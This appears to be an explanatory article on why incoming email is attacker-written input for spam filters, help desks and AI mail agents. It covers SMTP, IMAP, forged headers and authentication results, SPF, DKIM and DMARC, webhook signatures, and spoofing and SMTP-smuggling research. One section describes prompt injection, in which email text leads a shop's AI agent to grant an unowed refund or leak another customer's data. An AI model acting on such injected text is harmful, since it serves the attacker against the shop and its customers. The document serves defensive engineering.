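# Incoming email as attacker-written input to automated systems

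## How does an email reach a program, and what does the raw message contain?

A sender's mail software hands an email to a mail server, which passes it to the server that receives mail for the recipient's domain. The recipient's server stores the message or gives it to another program. That program may be a mail client such as Outlook, which displays the message for a person to read. It may also be a spam filter, a help desk system that opens a ticket for every message, an accounting system that reads invoices, or an AI agent that answers customers. These automated systems read the message, and often act on it, without a person reviewing it first.

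Anyone who knows an email address can write to it and put almost any bytes in the message. Email is therefore untrusted input to the receiving program, meaning data from an author whom the program's owner has no reason to trust. Security engineers draw a trust boundary between the systems an organisation runs or relies on and everything outside them, and email routinely crosses that boundary by design.

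Suppose a small online shop answers customers at support@shop.example. An AI agent reads the mailbox and can look up orders, issue refunds and send replies. A message arrives asking for a refund.

### The SMTP transaction

Mail servers pass messages along by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), in which the sending side, the client, issues short text commands and the receiving side, the server, answers with numbered replies. The refund request comes from a machine called out.post.example. That machine looks up in the domain name system (DNS) which server takes mail for shop.example, connects to it, and gives its own name. The mail transaction that follows has three steps, according to Klensin (2008), in *SMTP*, the standard now in force:

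1. `MAIL FROM:<dana@post.example>` gives the address to which servers should report delivery errors.
2. `RCPT TO:<support@shop.example>` names a recipient. The client can repeat this command for further recipients, and the server answers each one separately, with 250 to accept it or, typically, 550 if no such mailbox exists.
3. `DATA` announces the message itself. The server replies 354, and the client sends the text line by line and finishes with a line that holds a single period. If the server then answers 250, it has taken responsibility for the message.

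The addresses in the first two commands make up the envelope, which servers use to deliver the message. Mail clients show the From and To fields instead, which are lines of text inside the message. In the sample session in Flavio Copes' *The SMTP conversation*, a server accepts one recipient and refuses another, who has left the company. The server has not yet received any of the message at that point, so it cannot have used the To field to decide.

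The envelope sender and the From field don't have to match, and they often differ in legitimate mail. In Klensin's example, a mailing list puts its maintainer's address in the envelope so that error reports go to the maintainer instead of the person who wrote the post.

SMTP has no step that compares the envelope with the content. Klensin tells relays, the servers that pass mail onward, to forward the content without inspecting it. Relays must not validate header fields, and delivering servers are advised not to. All 128 ASCII characters, including control characters, have to reach the mailbox. Many servers do reject mail for policy reasons. Klensin and Murchison (2026), in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, note that a server may refuse a client whose stated name has no DNS record matching its IP address. But that checks only the connecting machine, and a well-configured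 machine can send any text.

The shop's server adds a Received field at the top of the message, with the name the client gave for itself and the IP address it connected from. On final delivery, the server also adds a Return-Path field, which records the address from the MAIL command.

### From the mailbox to code

The message now has to get from the shop's mail server to the shop's software. Three routes are usual.

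A program can fetch email using the Internet Message Access Protocol (IMAP), which lets a client log in to a mailbox on a server, list the messages and download them whole or in pieces. An automated reader uses the same protocol as a person's mail client, and either checks for new mail at intervals or keeps a connection open and waits for it.

To receive email through an inbound webhook, the shop points the DNS record for its domain at the mail provider's servers. When a message arrives, the provider usually parses it and then sends the sender, subject, texts and attachments as separate fields in an HTTP request to a web address that the shop has registered. Providers often sign these requests so that the shop can verify who sent them, but the signature doesn't vouch for the email inside, which a stranger wrote.

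The oldest route is a pipe. The mail server starts a script for each incoming message and writes the raw message to the script's standard input. The script has to do all the interpreting itself.

The routes differ in how much of the envelope they pass on. A pipe or a webhook can supply both envelope addresses along with the message. An IMAP client gets only the stored message, where Return-Path preserves the envelope sender but the envelope recipient may not be recorded. This matters to help desks that put a ticket number in the recipient address, as in support+4417@shop.example. Such an address also works only if the shop's server is set up for it. Klensin and Murchison observe that some delivery systems treat an address with a plus sign and a suffix as the same mailbox as the plain address, and others do not.

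### The raw message

The raw message is the complete text as transmitted, before any program has interpreted it. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2024), a draft revision of the format standard, describes a message as a series of header fields, then an empty line, then the body. A header field is a name, a colon and a value. A long field can continue on further lines if each begins with a space or a tab, and a program that reads the field rejoins the lines.

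This basic format covers only plain text. An extension called MIME (Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions) lets messages carry other kinds of data, and Andarzian, Meyers and Poll describe its main features in *Email Smuggling with Differential Fuzzing of MIME Parsers*. A Content-Type field gives the type of data that follows. If the type is "multipart", the field also sets a boundary string, and each line made of two hyphens and that string starts a new MIME part with its own header. A Content-Transfer-Encoding field gives the method the sender used to turn the data into ASCII characters. Base64, the usual choice for files, represents any bytes using a set of 64 characters.

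The refund request, as it sits in the shop's mailbox:

```
Received: from out.post.example ([192.0.2.25]) by mx.shop.example; Thu, 3 Dec 2026 09:14:07 +0000
Authentication-Results: mx.shop.example; spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=post.example; dmarc=fail header.from=reyes.example
Authentication-Results: mx.shop.example; dmarc=pass header.from=reyes.example
From: Dana Reyes <dana@reyes.example>
Reply-To: dana@post.example
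To: support@shop.example
Subject: Re: Order 4417
In-Reply-To: <order-4417@shop.example>
Content-Type: multipart/mixed; boundary="cut"

--cut
Content-Type: text/plain; charset=utf-8

The kettle arrived broken. Please refund order 4417.
--cut
Content-Type: text/html; charset=utf-8

<p>The kettle arrived broken. Please refund order 4417.</p>
--cut
Content-Type: application/pdf; name="receipt.pdf"
Content-Transfer-Encoding: base64

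JVBERi0xLjcK
--cut--
```

(To keep it short, the listing leaves out Return-Path, which would hold dana@post.example, as well as Date, Message-ID and MIME-Version. It also cuts the PDF down to its opening characters.)

Reply-To gives the address for replies, which in this example is in a different domain from the From address. In-Reply-To holds the identifier of an earlier message. Mail software uses this identifier to group messages into a conversation, and a help desk may use it to attach the new message to an existing ticket.

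A receiving server uses the Authentication-Results field to record the outcome of sender authentication, the checks called SPF, DKIM and DMARC that tie a message to an internet domain. The message has two such fields. The shop's server wrote the upper one, with a DMARC result of "fail" for reyes.example, the domain in the From field. The sender wrote the lower one before sending the message, with a result of "pass" and the name of the shop's server. Both fields have the same form in the raw text, so a program that searches for the field by name can pick the lower one and read "pass".

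The body carries the request twice, as plain text and as HTML. Mail programs more often wrap these two parts in an inner multipart/alternative container, which marks them as versions of the same text so that the recipient's client can choose between them. Either way, the sender writes both parts, and the format does not require them to match.

The standards for SMTP (RFC 5321) and the message format (RFC 5322) both date from October 2008. Revisions of both have been close to publication for some time. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, approved the revised *Internet Message Format* on 18 March 2025, according to the document's history page. In March 2026 the RFC Editor, the office that publishes the standards, still listed each revision as blocked by the other and by a companion document by Klensin and Murchison. That document was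 approved on 4 November 2026, but the project's IETF mailing list shows another draft of the SMTP revision on 2 December. The 2008 documents therefore remain current as of early December 2026.

### What IMAP returns

A program that fetches the refund request over IMAP can ask for it in several forms. The simplest is `BODY[]`, which returns the whole raw message, including the header fields despite its name. The server sends the message as a literal, which the IETF's *Internet Message Access Protocol (IMAP)* (August 2021 version) defines as a byte count in braces followed by exactly that many bytes. The client can find the end of the message by counting bytes, so nothing the sender wrote can be mistaken for the end of the server's reply.

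A program can also ask for `ENVELOPE`. The name is unfortunate, because the result has nothing to do with the SMTP envelope. The IMAP server builds it from header fields inside the message:

```
(NIL "Re: Order 4417"
 (("Dana Reyes" NIL "dana" "reyes.example"))
 (("Dana Reyes" NIL "dana" "reyes.example"))
 ((NIL NIL "dana" "post.example"))
 ((NIL NIL "support" "shop.example"))
 NIL NIL "<order-4417@shop.example>" NIL)
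```

The positions are always in this order: date, subject, From, Sender, Reply-To, To, Cc, Bcc, In-Reply-To and Message-ID. NIL marks a missing item. This message has no Sender field, so the server repeats From in that position. `ENVELOPE` doesn't include Received or Authentication-Results, so a program that reads only `ENVELOPE` gets Dana Reyes's name and reyes.example address, but not the failed check on that domain that the shop's own server recorded.

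The third form, `BODYSTRUCTURE`, is an outline of the MIME parts:

```
(("TEXT" "PLAIN" ("CHARSET" "utf-8") NIL NIL "7BIT" 52 1)
 ("TEXT" "HTML" ("CHARSET" "utf-8") NIL NIL "7BIT" 59 1)
 ("APPLICATION" "PDF" ("NAME" "receipt.pdf") NIL NIL "BASE64" 12)
 "MIXED")
```

(Real servers send this, like `ENVELOPE`, without the line breaks.) Each inner list gives a part's type, parameters, encoding and size in bytes. Text parts also include a line count. With this outline, a program can download the plain text as `BODY[1]` and leave the PDF on the server. To produce the outline, the IMAP server has to find the boundaries and read the small headers, so it is already interpreting the message for the program.

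### What a mail parser returns

A mail parser is a program or library that turns a raw message into separate fields, texts and files. For the refund request a typical one would return something like this:

```
from:        {name: "Dana Reyes", email: "dana@reyes.example"}
reply_to:    {email: "dana@post.example"}
to:          {email: "support@shop.example"}
subject:     "Re: Order 4417"
in_reply_to: "<order-4417@shop.example>"
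text:        "The kettle arrived broken. Please refund order 4417."
html:        "<p>The kettle arrived broken. Please refund order 4417.</p>"
attachments: [{filename: "receipt.pdf", type: "application/pdf", size: 9}]
```

Parsing removes the boundaries and decodes the twelve characters of base64 into nine bytes of a PDF file. Some companies do this step as a service. Nylas, which sells developers a common interface to Gmail, Outlook and other mailboxes, returns messages with the fields already separated. It recommends this arrangement for AI agents, partly because the model then never receives raw header fields. A developer who wants a DKIM signature or an unusual header field has to request the raw message. The default output is convenient for most purposes, but a program that relies on it may lack the lines it needs to check a sender.

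Parsing changes the form of the data but not who wrote it. The `name` field contains "Dana Reyes" because the sender typed it, and the same is true of the file name, the subject and the order number. A parser can check that `email` holds something shaped like an address, but not that the owner of that address sent the message. It is easy to forget that the sender wrote these values once they are in a database beside the shop's own records and look just like them.

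Andarzian and colleagues point out that a single message goes through the mail server's parser, then those of the virus and spam filters, then the mail client's. The shop's agent adds another parser.

### Programs that read mail unattended

Spam and virus filters are the most common programs that read email without human supervision. Help desks and issue trackers turn messages into tickets or comments, and invoice-processing programs copy amounts and account numbers into accounting systems. Mailing-list software forwards posts and carries out commands such as unsubscribe requests. Other programs sort delivery errors or send automatic replies. These programs mostly follow fixed rules, such as filing a message under the ticket number in its subject line.

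The shop's agent is instead built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. The developer gives the model tools, which are functions it can call to get information or change something, such as an order lookup or a refund. A mail agent is a system in which a language model reads email and can act through tools. Nylas describes the usual sequence as fetching the message, cleaning the body, having the model extract what matters, and acting on the result. Its examples are pulling an order number off a receipt, flagging a refund request, and routing a supplier's invoice.

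Fixed rules limit what a message can trigger, but a mail agent's next step depends on how the model interprets the wording. This allows prompt injection, where text in the data a model reads makes the model act for the text's author instead of its user. At the shop, such text might obtain a refund that nobody is owed. It might also lead to exfiltration, the transfer of private data to an attacker, for instance if the agent included another customer's address in its reply. That reply would go to dana@post.example, because mail software sends replies to the Reply-To address when a message has one.

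## Which parts of a received message did the sender write?

The shop's server wrote two of the nine header fields listed for the refund request, Received and the upper Authentication-Results, as well as Return-Path, which the listing leaves out. The sender wrote the other seven listed fields and the whole body. A developer who assumes an attacker wrote the entire raw message is therefore nearly right, and the exceptions are few enough to go through one by one.

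"The sender" is shorthand, because several parties help to write an ordinary email. *Email Architecture* (Crocker, 2009) lists who is responsible for each field. The author sets From, Reply-To, To and the headers of the MIME parts. The originator, which submits the message to the mail system on the author's behalf, sets Message-ID. Servers along the route add Received fields. But an attacker whose script connects directly to the shop's server can write all of these fields alone, except those the server itself adds, and the architecture doesn't require anyone to prove who they are. The shop therefore has to treat everything that came through that connection as the work of one author.

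| Line | Who wrote it | What a program may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Return-Path (not in the listing) | Shop's server, copying the client's MAIL command | The client gave this address for error reports |
| Received | Shop's server, but the name `out.post.example` came from the client | A machine at 192.0.2.25 delivered the message at 09:14:07 UTC |
| Authentication-Results, upper | Shop's server | The outcome of the shop's own checks |
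| Authentication-Results, lower | Sender | Nothing |
| Date, Message-ID (not in the listing) | Sender | Nothing about when the message was sent, or whether it is new |
| From, display name | Sender | What the sender wants to be called |
| From, address | Sender | Nothing by itself, and the shop's check on this domain failed |
| Reply-To | Sender | Where the sender wants the answer to go |
| To | Sender | Nothing about delivery, which depended on the envelope |
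| Subject | Sender | Which order the sender is asking about. "Re:" doesn't show that an earlier message exists |
| In-Reply-To | Sender | The sender knew or guessed this identifier |
| Content-Type and boundary | Sender | How the sender chose to divide the body |
| Plain text part | Sender | Somebody is asking for a refund |
| HTML part | Sender | The same, but only after comparing it with the plain text |
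| `application/pdf`, `receipt.pdf` | Sender | What the sender calls the file |
| Attachment data | Sender | Whatever an inspection of the bytes shows, but not that the shop issued the receipt |

### Sender-written values that look like records

The display name is free text, so the sender can enter the name of a real customer, a member of staff or a bank. Many mail clients show this name without the address. A program that looks up customers by display name will find whichever customer the sender named.

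Reply-To has legitimate uses, such as directing replies to a shared mailbox. But if the agent's reply contains order details, the shop would do better to send it to the address in its own record of order 4417 than to the post.example address.

The Date field contains whatever time the sender's software put there. If the shop accepts returns for thirty days and its program uses the Date field to check the deadline, a customer can backdate a late request and get a refund.

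A Message-ID is supposed to identify one version of one message, and programs often use it to skip duplicates. But nothing stops two messages from having the same identifier. If a stranger can predict an identifier and sends a message with it first, the program will skip the genuine message when it arrives. Crocker notes that there are no exact rules for when an edited message needs a new identifier, and concludes that Message-ID is not meant for any function with security implications.

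In-Reply-To holds one such identifier, and References usually holds those of the whole conversation. The sender copies them from earlier messages or makes them up. Anyone who can guess an order number can make up the shop's identifier, `<order-4417@shop.example>`. If the shop used a long random string instead, a match would show that the sender had seen a message from the conversation or had got the identifier from somebody who had, but it wouldn't show that the sender was the customer.

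Replies often include the earlier conversation below the new text. The sender's mail program pastes it in, and the sender can edit it before sending. A stranger could invent a whole conversation, including a message in which a shop's staff approve a refund. This is a particular problem for a mail agent, because the model needs the history to interpret a short reply and may treat the quoted text as a real record. The shop can check what its staff wrote in its own copies of sent mail.

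The sender also writes an attachment's file name and declared type. A part marked `application/pdf` could decode to a spreadsheet, a program or nothing recognisable. Software that depends on the type has to inspect the bytes. It should also choose its own name when it saves the file, since attackers have put file paths in the file name field.

Custom header fields, whose names traditionally begin with X-, can come from either the sender or the receiver. Spam filters commonly record a verdict in a field such as X-Spam-Status, but a sender can include the same field with a favourable verdict. A program can therefore rely on the field only if the receiver's filter removes incoming copies before adding its own. Some filters also write into the body. Crocker describes filters at an organisation's border that remove unacceptable content and add text to record what they did. This text is another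 exception to the rule that the sender wrote everything, but it is unreliable because the sender can type an identical notice that the message has been scanned.

### Received fields

In the shop's Received field, the client's IP address is much harder to fake than its name. The client can give any name in its greeting, including mx.shop.example, but the server takes the IP address from the connection. Crocker notes that a machine can send data under a false source address, but an SMTP client also has to receive the server's replies, which go to the address it claimed.

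The sender can also put invented Received fields in the message before sending it. For example, the sender could write a field claiming that a machine on the shop's own network handed the message to mx.shop.example. A program that searches all the Received fields for an internal address would find that machine's address and treat the message as internal.

The shop can distinguish the invented field from its own server's field by position. Klensin requires servers to add new Received fields at the top and to leave the existing ones unchanged and in order. One of the shop's servers handles each incoming message, so its program can use the first Received field and ignore the rest. With two servers, it would use the first two, and the second would contain the outside machine's address. Fields further down may well be accurate, and administrators use them to trace slow deliveries, but the shop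 can't tell an accurate one from an invented one by reading it.

The same approach works for Return-Path. Klensin permits the delivering server to remove copies already in the message but doesn't require it, so a program should read only the top one.

### Forged authentication results

*Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (RFC 8601; Kucherawy, 2019) defines the Authentication-Results field. The field begins with the name of the service that ran the checks, which in the example is `mx.shop.example`. It then lists each method with its result, and can add the property that the service examined. `spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=post.example` means that the SPF check passed for the domain in the MAIL command, and `dmarc=fail header.from=reyes.example` means that the DMARC check failed for the domain in the From field.

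The field usually has no integrity protection, so a program can't tell from the field alone whether it is genuine. Its reliability depends on whether it came from inside the trust boundary, which Kucherawy defines by who has authority over a server instead of where the server is. A server run by an outside company in a distant data centre can be inside the boundary if it works under the organisation's authority, as a small shop's mail server often does. Kucherawy gives no more precise definition because mail systems differ too much, and leaves each organisation to decide whose results to trust.

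A program inside the boundary can rely on a result only if nobody outside could have put it there. Kucherawy therefore requires a receiving server to delete any incoming Authentication-Results field that carries the organisation's own service name, unless the field came directly from another trusted server. The server does this before it adds its own result, so any remaining field that carries the service name `mx.shop.example` must have come from inside.

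The shop's server broke this rule by leaving the sender's "pass" in place below its own "fail". Kucherawy describes this attack, in which a sender forges a field with the receiver's domain and a favourable result, and a mail client treats it as genuine.

If the shop can't fix its server straight away, the agent's program could use only the topmost result. That works as long as the server adds a result to every message. If the checking service is down and the server delivers mail without a result, the forged result will be the topmost. Kucherawy also mentions testing whether a result appears above a Received field from a trusted server, as a genuine one should. But the shop's server put its result below its Received field, so this test would reject the genuine result along with the forged one.

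Deleting every incoming Authentication-Results field, whichever service it names, is the simplest and safest policy. According to Kucherawy, the organisation then loses results from outside services it trusts, and any digital signature that covers a deleted field stops verifying. A server can avoid the first problem by keeping a list of services whose results it accepts. Kucherawy is not much concerned about the second when the deleted field was forged, since a valid signature on a message with forged header fields is worth little.

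Programs that read the field should ignore it by default, and their list of trusted server names should start out empty. An administrator should add a name only after confirming that the server removes forgeries. Even then, a pass doesn't make a message trustworthy, because spammers can sign spam with their own domains.

Forwarded mail can contain further copies of the Authentication-Results field. A customer might attach an earlier email to a new one, as a MIME part of type `message/rfc822`. The attached email has its own header, which may include a copy with the shop's name on it, and servers rarely remove fields from inside attachments. Kucherawy advises mail clients to ignore these copies, because at best they record an old check, and the sender may have invented them. A program that searches the whole raw message for the field's name will still find them.

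Kucherawy also suggests avoiding the problem by storing the results outside the message. The border server would pass them to the delivering server through an extension to SMTP, and an IMAP client would fetch them as separate data. An outside sender could then no longer forge results by writing them into the message.

### Data from the IMAP server

IMAP already handles some information in this way. When the server stores a message, it assigns a unique identifier (UID), a number higher than the last one it assigned in that mailbox. The IETF's standard forbids the server to reuse a UID in the same mailbox unless it also changes a second number, UIDVALIDITY, to show that the numbering has restarted. The mailbox name, UIDVALIDITY and UID together identify one stored message whose content never changes. They are therefore better than Message-ID for recording which messages the agent has handled,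 although a message gets a new UID if someone moves it to another folder.

The internal date is when the message was received. For mail that arrived by SMTP, this is the time of final delivery, so the shop can use it to enforce its thirty-day limit. Copying or moving a message should leave the date unchanged. A program logged in to the mailbox can set a different date when it uploads a message, as happens when a company moves its old mail to a new server.

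Flags are labels such as `\Seen` and `\Answered`, which the server keeps for each message. A delivery program can mark suspicious mail with the `$Junk` and `$Phishing` flags. An outside sender can't set any of these flags, but anyone with access to the mailbox can. If an employee opens the refund request in webmail, the message becomes `\Seen`, and an agent that fetches only unseen messages will skip it.

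The server builds `ENVELOPE` from the message header and returns it in the same reply as the UID and internal date, where it looks just as official. Its date is the sender's Date field, which can differ from the internal date, and only the internal date comes from the shop's side. For `BODYSTRUCTURE`, the server counts the bytes in each part but copies the type and file name from the message. IMAP has no separate item for the connecting IP address, so a client has to read it from the first Received field.

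### Inbound webhooks

A webhook request also combines data from the provider with data from the email. The provider generates the request's timestamp and, usually, an identifier and a signature. The envelope recipient is easy to misjudge because the sender can choose part of an address that the provider accepts, such as the 4417 in support+4417@shop.example.

The shop's webhook address is on the public web, so anyone who discovers it can send it requests containing invented emails. The provider's signature lets the shop reject these requests, but not fraudulent emails that passed through the provider, because the provider signs the requests for those too.

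Providers differ in what they sign. According to Mailgun's *Securing Webhooks*, the company computes an HMAC, a code that only holders of a secret key can produce, from a timestamp and a random token. It sends all three values with the message fields, but the HMAC does not cover the sender, recipient or body. Someone who obtained the three values from a genuine request, perhaps from a log file, could reuse them in a request containing an invented email, and the signature would still match.

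SendGrid, a mail service owned by Twilio, signs the content of the request with a private key, and the customer checks the signature with a public key. This detects a change to any field, but the check needs the exact bytes that arrived. Twilio's *Securing your Inbound Parse Webhooks* warns that some web frameworks parse the request and separate the attachments before the developer's code runs, which makes the check fail. SendGrid sends a signature only if the customer has set up a security policy. A policy can instead use an access token, which identifies the caller but doesn't depend on the email's content.

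Resend, another mail provider, signs the body of its requests with a key specific to each webhook address, as its *Verify webhooks requests* explains. But the request it sends for an incoming email contains only metadata. According to skills.sh's *resend-inbound*, the shop's program has to fetch the text and attachments from Resend separately, so the signature doesn't cover the words that the model will read. Postmark doesn't offer HMAC signatures. Its *Webhooks overview* recommends a user name and password, and a list of the IP ranges from which the shop accepts requests.

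A signature alone doesn't stop replay, in which an attacker records a valid request and sends it again. The copy is identical, so its signature is still correct, and the shop might refund order 4417 twice. Svix's *Replay attack* recommends that the receiver also reject requests whose signed timestamp is too old, and remember the identifiers of recent requests so that it can reject repeats. Five minutes is a common age limit, and Mintlify's documentation for a Resend library gives it as the default. The receiver needs to keep identifiers only for that long, because the timestamp check rejects anything older.

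Mailgun lists both checks, limiting a request's age and remembering used tokens, as optional. It advises against a very strict time limit because requests can be delayed. Remembering tokens is more important with Mailgun than with the others, because it also prevents an attacker from attaching a used token to a different email. For SendGrid, Twilio describes the timestamp, which the signature covers, as a measure against replay.

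None of this helps if a customer sends the same email twice. The provider then makes two genuine requests, each with a fresh timestamp and a valid signature. To avoid paying twice, the refund tool has to check whether the shop has already refunded the order.

### Strangers' text in messages from honest senders

An attacker can write text in a message that someone else sends. Suppose the shop's website has a contact form, and the web server emails each entry to the support mailbox from forms@shop.example. A visitor wrote the text, but the shop's own server sent the message, so every check on the sending domain can correctly pass. If the agent treats mail from shop.example as instructions from staff, any visitor can give it instructions.

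Email has separate fields for a message's author and its sender, but they are often of little help. *Email Author Header Field* (2021) explains that From names the author and Sender names whoever first handled the message on the author's behalf. When the two are the same, Sender is optional and From stands for both. The contact form's message has only a From field, which contains the shop's address. That address correctly identifies the system that sent the message but doesn't show that somebody else wrote the body.

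Notifications from online services are similar. A calendar invitation has a title that the organiser typed, and a file-sharing notification includes a note from the person sharing the file. The service is the real sender in both cases, but a stranger may have written the part that matters.

Forwarding puts two people's words in one message. An employee who forwards a customer's complaint to the agent might write instructions above it. Crocker treats the forwarded email as a new message from the person forwarding it, who can add comments and change the original. If the original is pasted into the body, only the layout separates the employee's words from the customer's. A customer who expects the message to be forwarded can imitate that layout so that part of the complaint looks like the employee's comment.

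Automatic forwarding changes less of the message. When a mailbox redirects its mail to another address, the From field and the envelope sender stay the same, and only the envelope recipient changes. The shop's server then records the IP address of the forwarding server, which may have no connection with the author. A mailing list also keeps the author's name in the From field, even if it deletes attachments, adds text or replaces the Reply-To address.

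Bounces, the automatic reports of failed delivery, can bring an attacker's text from a reputable server. Servers send these reports to the envelope sender, which the client chose. An attacker can give support@shop.example in the MAIL command and write to a nonexistent mailbox at another company. If that company's server accepts the message before finding that it can't deliver it, the server sends a report to the shop, often with the original message enclosed. Administrators call these misdirected reports backscatter. Kucherawy advises servers that refuse mail after failed checks to do so during the SMTP session, before they have accepted responsibility for it. The shop can protect itself by looking for the enclosed Message-ID in its own records of sent mail, if its identifiers are hard to guess. Klensin requires delivery reports to have an empty envelope sender, but any client can leave the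 address empty, so this doesn't identify a genuine report.

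## What does a verified sender address prove?

The shop's server recorded that the refund request passed SPF for post.example and failed DMARC for reyes.example. Both results can be correct because the two checks apply to different domains.

### How SPF, DKIM and DMARC work

Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the IP address of the connecting machine. The owner of post.example publishes a DNS record that lists the IP addresses allowed to send its mail. When a client gives dana@post.example in the MAIL command, the shop's server looks up the list and finds the client's address, 192.0.2.25, on it, so SPF passes. Forwarded mail often fails this check because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's list.

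With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server uses a private key to sign the body and some of the header fields, and puts the signature in a DKIM-Signature field. That field also gives the signing domain, the name of the key and a list of the signed header fields. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from the signing domain's DNS records and verifies the signature. Forwarding usually leaves the signature valid, as long as the signed content doesn't change.

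*Composition Kills* (Chen, Paxson and Jiang, 2020) explains that neither SPF nor DKIM protects the From address that a recipient sees. An attacker can set up both for their own domain, write a bank's address in the From field, and pass both checks.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes this gap by comparing the domains. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current standard, give the receiving server these steps:

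1. Take the domain from the From field. If there is no domain, or more than one, the check normally stops without a result.
2. Look for a DMARC record in the DNS, for example at `_dmarc.reyes.example`. If no record applies, the result is "none".
3. Collect every domain that passed SPF or DKIM. For SPF, only the domain in the MAIL command counts, or the client's stated name if that command has an empty address.
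4. Compare each of these domains with the From domain. A single match is enough for a pass.

This kind of match is called alignment. In strict mode, the domains must be identical. In relaxed mode, the default that nearly all domain owners use, they only need to share an organisational domain, as mail.reyes.example and reyes.example do.

The table shows how this works for messages from dana@reyes.example, assuming that reyes.example has a DMARC record with relaxed alignment.

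| Envelope domain (SPF) | Signing domain (DKIM) | DMARC | How this might happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| post.example (pass) | no signature | fail | The refund request as the shop received it |
| post.example (pass) | post.example (pass) | fail | Dana's mail service signs with its own domain |
| post.example (pass) | reyes.example (pass) | pass | Dana has published the mail service's public key under her domain |
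| bounce.reyes.example (pass) | no signature | pass | Error reports go to a subdomain. Strict mode would give a fail |
| reyes.example (fail) | reyes.example (pass) | pass | Another mailbox forwards the message unchanged |
| list.example (pass) | reyes.example (fail) | fail | A mailing list adds a footer to the body |

The failed check on the refund request therefore means only that the shop has no evidence that reyes.example authorised the message. It doesn't prove a forgery, because Dana may send her mail through post.example without having set up a signature for her own domain. The request would have passed if it had come from dana@post.example and post.example had a DMARC record.

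### What changed in RFC 9989

The IETF published the new standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, as RFC 9989 on 19 May 2026. It replaced RFC 7489, a 2015 document from an industry group that was only informational. The basic test for a pass is the same, but servers now find the organisational domain differently.

Under RFC 7489, servers found the organisational domain using the Public Suffix List, a separately maintained list of domains such as .com and .co.uk under which independent organisations register names. They now use what Herr and Levine call a DNS Tree Walk. For mail.reyes.example, a server looks up DMARC records at that name, then at reyes.example, then at .example. The organisational domain is normally the shortest of these names that has a record. Registries can mark their own records with `psd=y`, which means the organisational domain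 is one level further down.

This change can affect which mail passes. Suppose a hosting company lets customers register names under host.example and publishes a DMARC record there without the `psd=y` tag. A server would then treat alice.host.example and bob.host.example as one organisation, and Bob could send mail that passes as Alice's. Alice can prevent this by adding `psd=n` to her own record or by requiring strict alignment. During the transition, servers that still use the old list may also get different results from those that use the new method.

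A DMARC record also includes a policy for failed messages: "none", "quarantine" or "reject". RFC 9989 replaces the old percentage setting, which servers had applied inconsistently, with a test flag. It also advises against "reject" for domains whose users might post to mailing lists, because lists often break the signatures. Under the RFC, receivers must not reject a message only because the sender's policy is "reject". A message that fails DMARC can therefore reach the shop's mailbox even when every server follows the standard, so the agent's program has to check the DMARC result itself.

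### What a pass leaves open

A DMARC pass establishes that the domain in the From field took responsibility for the message, either by authorising the server it came through or by adding a valid signature. Herr and Levine stress that a pass is not a judgement on the message or the domain's owner.

The checks don't cover the part of the address before the @ sign. If a message from manager@shop.example passes, the shop knows its own domain authorised the message, but it relies on its mail provider to stop other employees from using the manager's address. The checks also can't detect a stolen account. If a thief logs in with the manager's password, the provider sends and signs the thief's mail the same way it does the manager's.

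Mail from a lookalike domain can also pass authentication, because anyone can register a name such as reyes-mail.example and publish the right records for it. DMARC doesn't check the display name either.

A domain's owner may have authorised more senders than they realise. Herr and Levine warn that many organisations publish very broad SPF records, which can include the servers of large shared services. With relaxed alignment, somebody who controls the DNS of a single subdomain can send mail that passes DMARC for the main domain. The working group discussed dropping SPF from DMARC but didn't reach agreement.

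A verified sender address doesn't prove that an email's content is safe. An honest customer can forward an attacker's text, and a verified supplier can send an infected file. A mail agent should use the verification result to decide whose request it may be reading, but still treat the body as untrusted.

### Forged messages that passed

Chen and colleagues tested whether attackers could get around the checks when everyone had set them up properly. They looked at ten mail providers, including Gmail, Outlook.com and iCloud, and 19 mail clients, ten of which were the providers' own web interfaces. They found 18 kinds of attack, and every provider and client was vulnerable to some of them.

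At six providers, components of the same server interpreted the same domain name differently. Gmail's DKIM component, for example, read all of a specially constructed domain name, while its DNS component stopped at a null character in the middle. Gmail then fetched the attacker's public key and displayed a forged message as signed by facebook.com. The other five providers misread punctuation in domain names when they passed results from one component to another.

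All ten providers were open to attacks in which the server checked one address and the client displayed another. For example, if a message had two From fields, iCloud's server checked the first and its web client showed the last. Of eight providers that let customers send mail through other programs, only Outlook.com adequately checked that customers used their own From address. At the other seven, one customer could send a message in another's name with the provider's genuine signature on it.

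Google fixed two of the attacks immediately, and Zoho changed its servers. iCloud, Tutanota and Thunderbird said they were working on fixes. Microsoft took no action, saying the attacks relied on social engineering, and Yahoo mistook the report for a complaint about DNS settings.

The problem has outlasted the individual bugs from 2020. In 2024, *FakeBehalf* described new attacks that used the fields for sending mail on another person's behalf. Half of the 16 providers and all 20 clients tested were vulnerable. *Authenticated SMTP users may spoof other identities*, a 2025 warning from the US vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, describes how ambiguous From fields can still get spoofed messages past SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

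### SMTP smuggling

In 2023 Timo Longin, a researcher at the security company SEC Consult, found that some mail servers used different rules for detecting the end of a message. The SMTP standard requires two characters, a carriage return and a line feed, at the end of each line. Some receiving servers also accepted incomplete line endings around the period that marks the end of a message.

An attacker with an ordinary account at a mail provider could exploit this by hiding a nonstandard end-of-message marker in the body, followed by more SMTP commands. The provider's server passed everything on as one message, but the receiving server treated the marker as the end of that message and what followed as a new one, with whatever sender the attacker had chosen. Because the new message came from the provider's IP address, it passed SPF, and often DMARC, for any domain that sent mail through that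 provider.

Longin opened accounts at 12 providers to test how their servers handled such endings. According to SEC Consult's *SMTP Smuggling* (2023), an attacker could impersonate about 1.35 million domains through GMX and its parent company Ionos, and millions more through Microsoft's Exchange Online. On the receiving side, the widely used mail servers Postfix and Sendmail accepted the nonstandard endings by default. Cisco's email gateway, whose cloud version was used by about 40,000 domains, accepted a different nonstandard ending by default, which many more providers let through.

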